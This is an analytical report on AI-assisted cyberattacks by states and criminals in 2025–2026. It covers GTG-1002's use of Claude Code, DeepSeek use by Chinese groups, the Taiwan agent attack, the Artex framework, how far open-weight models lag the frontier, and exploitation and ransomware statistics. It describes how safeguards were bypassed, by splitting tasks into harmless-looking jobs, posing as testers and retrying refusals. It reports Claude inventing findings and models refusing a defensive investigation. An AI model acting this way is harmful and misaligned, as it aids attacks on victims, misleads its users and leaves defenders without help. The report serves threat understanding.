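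A cyberweapon could be dangerous even if it didn't work. Saxe imagined a government spending between $100 million and $1 billion on training open-weight models to carry out cyberattacks, in the hope of achieving strategic surprise. The people running such a programme would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it could do, and nobody could test it properly before a war. Saxe and the host worried that these exaggerated claims might help persuade a leader already looking for a reason to fight to start a war.

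Surveillance of dissidents depends heavily on getting into phones. Governments already buy spyware for this, such as Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, but good phone exploits are expensive, so they have to choose their targets. If models made exploits cheaper, governments could watch many more journalists and exiles. Models could also read and translate the stolen messages, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the Enron emails, and people might go to prison because of what a model found. Up-to-date phones are still difficult targets, and a single update can fix the flaw an exploit relies on. A government can often seize phones within its own borders or order the telephone company to hand over records, so hacking is most useful against people abroad.

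Smaller states may gain more than the leading powers. Saxe expects this because agents could do work that these states would otherwise have to spend a decade training people to do. RAND succeeded cheaply with Claude Code after its human participants had struggled, which supports Saxe's view. Agents could enable scores of governments to spy on their neighbours. These governments would still lack the inside knowledge that large intelligence services collect, and small countries have more to fear from retaliation.

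### From writing help to running an attack

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used language models to research targets, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing messages. The companies saw no new kinds of attack, and people still did the hacking.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and believes the group, which it calls GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. It confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

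The attackers had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. This deception worked for long enough to start the campaign, but the amount of activity eventually exposed them. They relied almost entirely on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

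People made four main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, allowed Claude to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan. In another, it spent two to six hours going through a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep.

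At those rates, each target that went through both sequences would take seven to 30 minutes of a person's time, so one operator could in principle handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. This estimate excludes the work of building the harness and all failed attempts, but it shows why the arrangement would appeal to an intelligence service with too few hackers.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. At its peak, the activity reached several operations a second, which is good evidence that a person was not typing the commands. The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. An agent may make many trivial requests for every important decision, so Claude's share of the activity may differ from its share of the skilled work.

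Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Its 13-page report names no victims, doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state, and includes no internet addresses, malicious files or other traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. Anthropic also had something to gain, because the report recommends Claude for defence. But the report also made Claude's safeguards look weak and Claude's work look sloppy, which would be unlikely in an advertisement. Outsiders could not check the report's central claims in 2025, but later cases have made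 them easier to believe.

### Chinese state groups and DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research company, says Chinese state hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. Bloomberg reported the claim in August in *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026).

NDTV's *Chinese hackers use DeepSeek to scale up cyberattacks, researchers say* reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code. According to CybersecAsia, another group, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

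The evidence that AI caused the doubling is weaker. TeamT5 compared the groups before and after they adopted AI, but the groups may have become busier for other reasons, such as new orders or more staff. The size of any increase also depends on what counts as an attack. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, up 6% on the year before, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). A total that large must be mostly automated probes, so even a large rise in serious break-ins would barely change it.

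TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said the groups like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and refuses few requests. They would like to use Western models, but getting around the safeguards takes much more effort. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is more capable than DeepSeek but costs too much to use widely. Experienced state hackers therefore use a model some way behind the frontier, which suggests that they mainly want cheap labour. Safeguards on Western models seem to slow them down rather than stop them, since the Center for AI Safety notes that some groups have successfully used Claude Code and ChatGPT.

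### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published an account of an attack on an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the attackers' system. The attackers had combined two freely available harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw. Over four days in July, their AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

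The agents changed their approach when something failed. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes "Learning Cycles", in which they searched vulnerability databases and published research for methods that might work on these systems. The agents also scanned a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and the government's suppliers for weaknesses. AsiaOne reports only a scan of the nuclear agency, though some coverage suggested that the agents had also broken into it.

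None of this required superhuman skill. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck pointed out that the agents got in through familiar mistakes, such as passwords based on employee numbers and a login check that somebody had switched off. The agents also looked for unknown flaws, but nothing they found led to a working exploit on the live systems. Hogue-Spears was impressed by how they connected the steps, using a guessed password to open a new session and then trying parts of the system the account had never used. Up to eight agents worked at the same time.

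People disagree about how autonomous the attack was. The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center called it the first known fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents, and Dream called it "near-autonomous". Dream also thought building the system had taken considerable skill. These accounts are consistent if people chose the targets, built the harness and did some of the hacking, while agents decided most of the steps in between. That division of labour would be similar to the one Anthropic described, but with software that anyone can download.

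The attackers were probably Chinese. Their notes were in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and Beijing would want to spy on their targets. Neither Dream nor Taiwan's government publicly blamed China. A Chinese-speaking operator could also be a contractor or an independent hacker hoping to sell the data. Dream declined to share its files with Reuters, so other researchers can't easily settle the matter.

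Other reports show similar methods elsewhere in Asia. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that Chinese operators had used to attack government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan with Claude Code and DeepSeek, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators stole employee data from a Thai government system. They also targeted financial companies on three continents, which is more typical of criminals than of spies. In July, Hunt.io watched an AI agent explore another Thai victim's network largely by itself, according to its report *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. These cases overlap in their tools, targets and hosting, so the same people may be behind some of them.

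### Iran, the United States and its allies

The evidence about Iran comes from two sets of incidents. On 19 August 2026, CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code to attack control equipment common in water systems, energy generation and chemical plants. It did not say who they were. Three days later, news emerged that Iranian hackers had broken into a British power plant in July, causing a four-day shutdown. According to the Center for AI Safety, experts told Axios that the same Iran-backed group was reasonably likely to be behind both. If the experts are right, AI may already be helping a state with sabotage as well as spying. But the sign of AI use comes from the American attacks, and the British shutdown alone doesn't show that the attackers needed AI.

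Much less is public about the United States and its allies. Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a startup building AI agents to hack foreign targets. Saxe said small contractors find flaws for the NSA and the armed forces, and that with coding agents "you can basically pay for bugs with tokens". He also said that if he were at the NSA, he would want to train the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 for its operations. These are signs of spending and interest, but they don't show how often US agencies use AI agents in real attacks or how well the agents perform.

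The lack of reports is poor evidence that these governments are holding back. They classify their operations, and many of the companies that publish detailed accounts of state hacking are based in the United States, Israel or Taiwan. These companies have little reason to expose their own governments or allied ones, which may also be their customers.

### What threat reports cannot show

An AI developer can see only what people do with its own models on its own servers. Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI developer would have seen what it was doing. Banning state hackers may therefore make their hacking less visible without reducing it much, if they switch to models that nobody monitors.

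Victims know more about the damage but often do not disclose it. In August 2026 the US government said it had discovered attacks on the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate. It did not say whether the attackers had used AI.

Many of the best-documented cases became known because somebody was careless. Dream found its archive online, and Hunt.io found directories that the operators had left open. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned of another campaign because the attacking agent had accidentally made its files public. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia* describes 66 operations run from one exposed server over 16 days. The last two cases show no link to a government.

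The known cases leave out careful operators, so states may be more skilled at AI-assisted hacking than these cases show. The cases may also make agents look more autonomous than they usually are, because people who let an agent run unattended are the most likely to leave its files exposed.

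## Use by criminals and lone individuals, and the models they can get

A good model could change what gangs and lone individuals can do much more than what intelligence agencies can do. Agencies can already recruit and train hackers, so a model mostly gives them more of what they have. A person working alone has only the skills they have learned, and a gang is limited to the people it can find and trust.

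### What individuals managed before AI

In his essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier argues that skill used to limit the damage one person could do because few people had it, and the years they spent acquiring it usually taught them a professional code as well. For example, any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare. People who get the same ability from a tool skip the training and often don't belong to a profession with such a code.

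In hacking, the scarcity of skill probably mattered more than the professional code, because many hackers teach themselves. Robert Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell, had formal training and still released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet in November 1988. It got into machines through flaws in common network software and by guessing passwords. Morris apparently meant it to spread unnoticed, but it infected the same machines again and again until they were too slow to use. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators cleaned up most of the damage within days, and a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

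In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, malware that took over home routers, cameras and similar devices by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. At its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 devices, which its makers could order to flood a website with traffic until it failed. One of them published the code. That October, other people used it to attack Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. The three makers pleaded guilty the following year.

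A few people could therefore disrupt much of the internet long before language models existed, by automating simple steps that worked on every machine with the same weakness. Mirai could not have entered a company's network, read its files and worked out what to do next, because that part of an attack differs from victim to victim. A person used to have to do that part for each victim, but AI agents can now do it.

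### What a model changes for one person and for a gang

In ransomware gangs, some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access, others write the malware, and others carry out the attack or negotiate with the victim. A model lets a lone attacker fill roles they could not have hired anyone for. It also lets a gang attack more victims per member and rely on fewer people who expect a share or might talk to the police.

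An attacker starts by finding targets. Tools that scan the internet for vulnerable machines have long existed, but they produce long lists that somebody has to read. A model can look up who owns each machine on the list and how much money the owner has. During the intrusion, it can fill gaps in the attacker's knowledge, as it did for many participants in Yu and colleagues' trial.

Models may save an intruder the most after the break-in. A person who spends two minutes on each page would need more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work, to read 100,000 stolen pages. Those pages come to roughly 70 million tokens. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, a model could read all the pages for between $1 and $32. The real price might be higher, because an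 agent on a range rereads much of the same text, and providers usually charge less for reread text than for new text.

A model can then use what it has read to set a ransom the victim could afford, write the demand in the victim's language and handle dozens of negotiations at once.

Collecting and keeping the money is still difficult. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein broke into the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex and stole nearly 120,000 bitcoins. Over the next five years, he moved only about a fifth of them out of the wallet that first received them, because anyone can trace Bitcoin payments. US agents arrested him in 2022 and seized most of the rest, then worth $3.6 billion. A model could suggest ways to hide the money, but the thief would still need exchanges, accounts or accomplices to make it spendable, and any of these could lead the police to the thief.

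More victims also mean more investigations. If each victim gives the police an independent 2% chance of identifying the attacker, someone who attacks 17 organisations has a 29% chance of being identified, and someone who attacks 200 has a 98% chance. Many ransomware gangs reduce this risk by living in countries that won't extradite them, but a lone attacker in Britain or the United States doesn't have that protection. These limits matter less to attackers who want revenge or destruction, since they have no ransom to collect and may not care about prison.

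### The extortion of 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

Claude helped at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-login systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks and sorted the stolen files. It went through the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim an alarming ransom note. Backups would have been no defence, because the operator stole the victims' files instead of encrypting them as ransomware gangs usually do.

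Anthropic thought such a campaign would once have taken a team. The case is good evidence that a model can give one person the reach of a small gang, but weaker evidence about what it can do for a novice. The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included their preferred methods, so they probably knew how such attacks work. Anthropic did not name the victims or report whether any of them paid. The operator also relied on Anthropic, which could see the whole operation and banned the accounts.

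Another case in the same Anthropic report is closer to Schneier's worry about people with ability but no skill. A seller apparently based in Britain offered ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have made it work without Claude.

### Artex and the European Commission

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own harness. Artex, a free harness made for penetration testing, works with almost any language model. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands. A Chinese security engineer released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July or August (reports differ), and hackers were misusing it within weeks.

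On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers were using Artex against governments and companies around the world (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI also warned that Artex let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once.

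The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes two notable campaigns. In one, attackers who wanted money stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so the South Korean thefts are better evidence of what criminals do with Artex.

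Amazon also described an operation in which Artex agents stole the keys that customers use to access commercial AI models, then used those keys to run their search for more. In another, attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. If that works reliably, AI will also make it easier to launder money.

The developer denied responsibility for any crimes and removed Artex from GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of attackers may differ from this count because researchers and legitimate testers also run Artex, and careful criminals hide their control panels.

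The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission staff had trouble with payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified it as Artex. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) calls the attack the first AI-assisted cyberattack the EU had reported.

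The attack disrupted a large institution, but the Commission caused some of the disruption by taking services offline to protect them. By 19 November, its investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attacker could have been a gang, a government or one person. The Commission had disclosed two other breaches earlier in the year, so the attacker may not have needed unusual skill to get in.

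### The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

Artex was also the main framework behind the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported on 24 November. Martin reports that the agency named five others and said they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network that they could use later.

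The NCSC had not seen these attacks exploit any new weaknesses, and thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of them. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The US agency CISA came to similar conclusions in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It reported many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. It found that the frameworks had made attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but had not changed their techniques or the vulnerabilities they used.

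Noise helps only defenders who can react in time. If an alert goes off at 2 a.m. on Sunday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the intruder has had 31 hours, and some Artex users needed fewer than three. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) therefore recommends that software revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. This conflicts with Chismon's view that a person should weigh each action first, but waiting may give the intruder enough time to finish.

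US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of an executive order (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so the phrase in the FBI's title does not imply that the attackers' tools are superhuman. It is impossible to tell how many of the attackers were individuals because the FBI announced no arrests and named no culprits.

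It is also unclear how much skill they had. The FBI wrote of "minimal technical expertise". The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports an earlier warning from Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC about AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". But Whitehouse was discussing finding and exploiting hidden flaws at scale, whereas Artex users mostly exploit familiar ones. A beginner with a ready-made framework may be able to exploit familiar flaws but not find and exploit hidden ones at scale. Even with Artex, people choose the targets and supervise the agents, and someone who understands the results will waste fewer attempts.

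### Which models criminals can get

Researchers can measure access by finding out which models criminals can get, what those models cost, how often they refuse requests, and how much less capable they are than the best models. Developers and governments have tried several ways to keep the best models from criminals.

Under restricted release, a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A vetted-user programme works on a larger scale by having applicants prove who they are and what work they do. Approved users get a version that refuses fewer requests, and the developer monitors them. OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra this way. Both methods depend on every approved organisation keeping its accounts secure, because a thief who takes over an account may get its permissions too. Amazon and the NCSC found that criminals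 already steal and resell access to commercial models, although an ordinary customer's key gives access only to the ordinary version with its safeguards.

Export controls restrict users by nationality. The US Department of Commerce, for example, required a licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell who was foreign, so it switched both models off in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw them within days. Export controls make more sense against foreign governments than against crime, since they leave American criminals with access and cut off legitimate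 foreign users such as Canadian hospitals.

Ordinary users face safeguards, but testers have been able to break them. Safeguards hardly matter on open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse, and once people have copied it, the developer can't ban users or withdraw it.

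Artex users mostly rely on such models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most used on the attackers' installations it analysed, because they were capable, cheap and raised no visible objection when users described their work as penetration testing. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most groups other than highly capable states would adapt commercial and open-source models in the period to 2027.

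An open-weight model may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. An individual would have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts the model, and either may leave a record. Smaller open-weight models avoid this problem but are usually less capable.

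### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. It tested each model on 70 of its standalone hacking tasks, allowing five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months.

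AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The study that Import AI described used a different method and found a gap of 5.7 months, which makes the estimate more credible. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is least reliable for the hardest hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do better with them.

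DeepSeek V4-Pro's lower price adds to the concern. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, and so could accept a much lower success rate per attempt.

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing on known browser flaws. The previous best open-weight model scored 24%. The table compares Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models at the time.

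| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The testers had disabled some of the closed models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the publicly sold versions of those models may be smaller than the tests suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Still, the result showed that a model whose weights would soon be public could take over a weakly defended network by itself.

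The lag also seems to depend on the skill. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. But Kimi K3 finished none of the exploits that closed models completed about half the time. Open-weight models may therefore take longer to catch up at writing difficult exploits than at linking familiar steps together, which is most of what Artex users need.

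### When individuals could have today's best abilities

AISI's estimate allows a rough forecast of when anyone could download a model that does what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve that range, in September 2026. AISI published the results for both Astra models on 1 December, and the forecast uses that as a late starting date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

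| Starting point | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1 December 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |

These dates depend on open-weight developers matching a sudden jump as quickly as they matched gradual progress. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether they would, because its comparison covered frontier progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The dates also depend on developers continuing to publish the weights of their best models. A company could stop to protect its sales, or the Chinese government could forbid publication. Newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, released after AISI's comparison, could shorten the wait.

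To use a downloadable model, an individual attacker also needs a suitable harness and enough computing power. If an open-weight model needed 73.1 million tokens for Zero Energy, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run, the attempt would cost about $34 at GLM-5.2's price. An individual could easily afford to try again, even after several failures. The forecast also covers only the best models on sale today. By mid-2027 the leading developers will probably have stronger ones, and defenders may have used them to repair many of the flaws that today's models could find.

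### Whether restriction helps

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so even a few months are valuable if defenders use them. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Defenders have so far used the time unevenly. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws that Anthropic's models had found, while companies such as Mozilla had fixed their own software much faster. Restricting access therefore helps most when the people who get early access can also make the repairs.

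Critics reply that restricting models does not stop attackers who already have adequate tools. Schneier expects people to pass open-weight models around as they once did script-kiddie tools. He thinks monitoring users and reporting malicious requests would gain "a few months at best", and doubts that developers should rely on it. The Center for AI Safety points out that models behind the frontier can raise the threat just by increasing the number of attacks. Skilled attackers can also get more out of a weaker model with a good harness. Restrictions can hurt defenders too. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in at the company.

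The two sides roughly agree on how long a delay would last, with Schneier putting it at a few months and AISI at four to seven. They disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile, which depends on the kind of attack. Keeping Mythos or Astra from the public does not stop someone using DeepSeek to look for weak passwords and unpatched machines, which is how most of the attacks of autumn 2026 worked. It may stop the same person from doing original research on a well-secured network, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. For now, the delay therefore protects the best-defended organisations more than the kitchen-equipment company, which benefits only if its part-time IT person uses the time to install updates.

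## Incident counts, losses and models of harm

By autumn 2026, AI models could take over simulated company networks, and criminals could download agents that did much of an attack for them. Some statistics for 2026 look much worse than those for 2025, as we would expect if these abilities led directly to damage. Attackers exploited more flaws and ransomware gangs claimed more victims, but nobody has shown how much of either increase came from AI or how much it cost.

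### The exploited share of recorded flaws

VulnCheck lists a flaw as exploited once there is evidence that attackers have used it. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) counted 495 new entries in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% in late 2023. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in mid-November.

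If the number of flaws doubles and the share that is exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, 50,000 flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400. The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the share falls. This happened in the first half of 2026, when newly exploited flaws increased by 10% on the previous six months and CVEs increased by 45%.

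If 1.4% of the roughly 100,000 CVEs published by 13 November had been exploited, there would be about 1,400 newly exploited flaws, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) recorded for all of 2025. That is probably too high. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws, had only 674 for the first eight months of 2026, so the total would have had to double in under eleven weeks. The 1.4% may be the figure for the first half of the year. Zero Day Clock also advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVEs. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which lowers the exploited share even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

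Google's list of exploited flaws is shorter but has grown faster. Greig reports that it had 141 for January to August 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a monthly average of 18, up about 70% from 10.5. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. If the total includes these zero-days, exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from 2.5 a month to seven.

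Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to study fixes and turn them into exploits, which is often easier than finding a new flaw. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week. At 11 a month, zero-days would total 132 in a year, and TechInformed reports that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. That would be more than the marginal rise Woollacott describes.

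Exploitation rose, but both lists grew more slowly than the monthly number of new CVEs, which more than doubled between January and August. This is consistent with Martin's 3 November report that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery.

Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI. He concluded that AI's effect on exploitation had been "real but modest" and that the fears were overhyped. The comparison suggests that flaws found with AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws once they are public. But it leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

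### Ransomware, breaches and insurance claims

Ransomware gangs claimed 2,627 attacks between July and September 2026, according to the research firm Comparitech. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that this was the highest quarterly total ever and 61% more than a year earlier. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives a total of almost 3,000 for the same quarter. The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone, a high for the year (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*).

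In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches. The ransomware figures make that claim harder to defend, but they come mostly from the gangs. Victims had confirmed 247 of the 2,627 attacks, about 9%. Gangs have reasons to exaggerate, and they usually publish a victim's name to put pressure on one that hasn't paid. If more victims refuse to pay, the published list can grow even if the number of break-ins doesn't. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several large organisations refused to pay that quarter.

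One break-in can also produce several claims. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The gang later began adding MIP's clients to its website to get ransoms from them too.

Coker offers AI only as a possible explanation for the increase. In July, researchers described a campaign called JadePuffer as probably the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by AI, but one campaign can't account for hundreds of extra victims. Some of the most active gangs don't need to exploit software. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners at law firms that gangs are phoning them and tricking them into giving up data. A language model may have helped prepare those calls, but the victims would have no way of knowing.

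Data on breaches arrives with a delay. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, more than by any other method. Organisations' median time to install fixes rose from 32 days to 43. Slower patching would make exploitation more common even if attackers had no new tools.

Insurance claims are better evidence of money lost, because the victim has to document the loss. But they can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. British insurers paid £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, more than three times the 2023 total, before the strongest hacking models existed. Claims also leave out many losses, because some companies have no cyber cover and others have policies that pay only part of the cost.

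### Why the data is late and incomplete

Attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. Only 422 of them were published that year, a number CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* also gives, and the other 462 were older. Many flaws published in 2026 could therefore appear in the exploitation figures for 2027 or later. The delay may be shrinking, since Garrity found that the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

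Somebody also has to notice an attack before it can be counted. VulnCheck runs decoy computers with real flaws to see who attacks them. In November 2026 it set up decoys running OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five new flaws within a day of the flaws getting CVE numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, but none of the five flaws was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in early December. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its decoys in the first half of the year had made it onto that list.

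Victims also under-report. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) describes research that found a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims. Official loss figures can therefore be far too low. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $12.5 million in ransomware losses for 2024, but one victim, the US payment company Change Healthcare, paid a $22 million ransom that year. The FBI's figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and many victims report no amount.

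No public dataset reliably records whether an attacker used AI. Saxe told ChinaTalk that outsiders cannot directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI. He also said that, as far as he knew, no friendly government was tracking all the signs. He wants a new organisation to estimate their use of AI with statistical models.

### What past attacks cost

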